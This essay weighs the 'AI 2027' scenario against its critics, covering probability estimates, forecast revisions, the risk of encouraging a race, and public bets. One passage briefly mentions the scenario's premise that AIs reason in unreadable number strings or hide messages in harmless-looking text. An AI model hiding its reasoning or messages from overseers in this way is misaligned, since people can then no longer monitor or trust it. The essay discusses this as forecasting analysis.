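The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, does a much harsher version of this calculation. He lists eight conditions for the scenario's "race" ending, including reliable AI, a new way for models to reason and humans who give up without a fight. He gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%, for which he offers no calculation. At 50% each, the chance would be about 0.4%, and at 80% it would be about 17%.

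Marcus also assumes, for simplicity, that the eight conditions are independent, but a world where AI automates coding early is probably also one where it automates research early. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, one where progress is easy and each of ten steps has a 99% chance, and another where each has an 81% chance. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises from 35% to 51%. Correlation raises the result this way only if the 90% is each step's chance considered alone. If it is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps happened, it already includes the correlation, and the chance of all ten remains 35%.

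Many failed predictions would also change the story without refuting its main claims. In the scenario, AIs begin to reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. The authors say that if this doesn't happen, something else might have a similar effect, such as AIs learning to hide messages in harmless-looking text. They also say the story would be much more optimistic if AIs still reason in mostly honest English when they automate research. A critic therefore has to show which failed predictions would prevent the bad outcome and which would only change how it comes about.

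Other failures would only cause delay. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. If each had an independent 30% chance, there would be a 66% chance of at least one, but a story made of the most likely next steps would include none of them. Such a story will therefore tend to run too fast. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* stresses that apparently nobody involved in *AI 2027* expected events to go as fast as it depicts. In the discussion of *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lifland said that *AI 2027* was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he had given about a one-in-five chance that things would move faster.

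### What a single story hides

Inference Magazine's reviewer of *AI 2027* agrees that AI progress will be very quick, but objects that a story with exact dates hides how uncertain its authors were. Lifland's 80% range for how long AI would take to gain one of the skills that separate benchmark success from real engineering ran from two weeks to 18 months. His 80% range for making such an AI cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years. The reviewer thinks a superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035.

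The authors published these ranges, along with full probability distributions, in supplements that far fewer people read than the story. Readers who see only the story can mistake its dates for the authors' expected dates, as some newspapers did with 2027.

The review also questions how much 200,000 automated coders would achieve. It argues that AI companies lack computing power for experiments more than they lack programmers, and expects such coders to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast, whereas the scenario's forecast assumed 5 times. That objection is unresolved. The review also complained that the scenario's revenue figures were far too high, but a year later actual revenue was ahead of the scenario.

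Vivid detail can also make a scenario more believable while making it less probable. Marcus compares the scenario to an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described a politically active woman called Linda. Many people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

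Marcus thinks *AI 2027* has the same effect, helped by techniques from thrillers. He argues that when the scenario can't explain how a new AI works, it cuts to the president hearing about it in a briefing. This criticism is partly unfair, because *AI 2027* explains several of its technical guesses at length, including one modelled on the training of the Go program AlphaGo. But an explanation of how a method could work isn't evidence that it will succeed in a given month.

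Charts can also make guesses look like measurements. The time-horizon graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error, and the authors later replaced the curve. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the original curve predicted but 104% as fast as a central curve from the same model. In a critique of that model, Titotal argues more broadly that its results depended on a few weakly supported inputs.

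Kokotajlo replied to Collier that detail can also make a possibility less convincing, because writers sometimes discover plot holes that they can't fix. That seems right for writers, but it is less reassuring about readers, who see only the final version. Kokotajlo regards scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasts, not a replacement.

Critics' claims should be scored the same way. In 2025, Marcus thought AI agents were far more likely to remain demonstrations "for years" than to contribute to AI research by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a September 2025 report that the coding agent Claude Code was already earning more than $500 million a year. Marcus was right to doubt that AI would produce reliable agents and original scientific ideas by that December, but wrong that agents would remain demonstrations for years.

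### Whether such stories encourage a race

Marcus's most serious charge is about the scenario's effects. He argues that stories of imminent superintelligence advertise OpenAI and Anthropic, which helps them raise money, and that stories about conflict between the United States and China strengthen hawks in both countries, who then want to spend more and regulate less. In the scenario, American leaders are "jubilant" about a chance to overturn the nuclear balance. The Inference review doubts they would be, because both sides would find the prospect frightening.

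Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending either ending. Marcus is also wrong that they never consider cooperation with China, since officials in the scenario discuss a treaty in August 2027 and the slowdown ending includes one. But the scenario could still encourage a race despite its writers' intentions, because a government might remember the warning that a six-month lead could be decisive and forget the extinction that follows. Nobody has measured whether *AI 2027* did more to alarm people or to encourage them to race. The scenario's accuracy can't settle this, because a correct forecast could speed up a race as easily as a mistaken one.

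### When forecasters change their dates

The AI Futures Project's median dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. One should expect revisions in both directions from forecasters who follow noisy evidence, although to a critic they can look like a forecast that adapts to anything. If forecasters could predict the direction of their next revision, they should already have made it.

A forecast date can move back every year even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year until it occurs. Its median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves back a year for each year the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who publishes only that median can never be shown to be wrong. Publishing probabilities for nearer dates as well solves this, because readers can score a series of them. The same forecast, for example, implies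 a 41% chance within five years.

A revision is most convincing when the forecaster has said in advance which evidence would matter. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo listed uplift studies, revenue and time horizons among the evidence they would follow. In April they moved their dates earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. FutureSearch also moved its forecast for a superhuman coder that month, from 2032 to 2031. The reasons it gave were more about political parallels with *AI 2027*, which are weak evidence about when AI will outperform the best programmers.

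Some revisions reflect little new evidence. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, another forecaster compared his own medians with the group's, then withdrew the comparison after rechecking his numbers, saying that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Since careful forecasters can change their dates just by thinking again, a change of a few months doesn't mean much.

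A different risk with the pace method is that slow progress may never lead the grader to reject the scenario. If progress is 65% as fast as predicted, the grader stretches the timeline and keeps the story, and could do the same at 40% or 20%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they set no threshold for deciding that. A forecaster could set one in advance, for example by agreeing to abandon the scenario if progress stays below half the predicted pace for two years.

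Forecasts with very wide ranges are also hard to refute. Lifland's August forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder had an 80% range of more than 40 years, so hardly any date in the next four decades would count strongly against it. The group's model made much more precise short-term predictions, and one of them failed within three months, when METR's results implied far more acceleration than even the model's most aggressive version had predicted. The authors reported the failure themselves.

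Bets are a useful check because nobody can revise them afterwards. Diego Basch, a sceptic, bet the authors $100 at even odds that AI won't reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The researcher Jan Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, as judged in April 2028. The authors win $800 if *AI 2027* is at least as accurate and lose $100 if it isn't, so they need only a one-in-nine chance of winning to break even on average. They still joked in their announcement that they were "basically giving money away to Jan".
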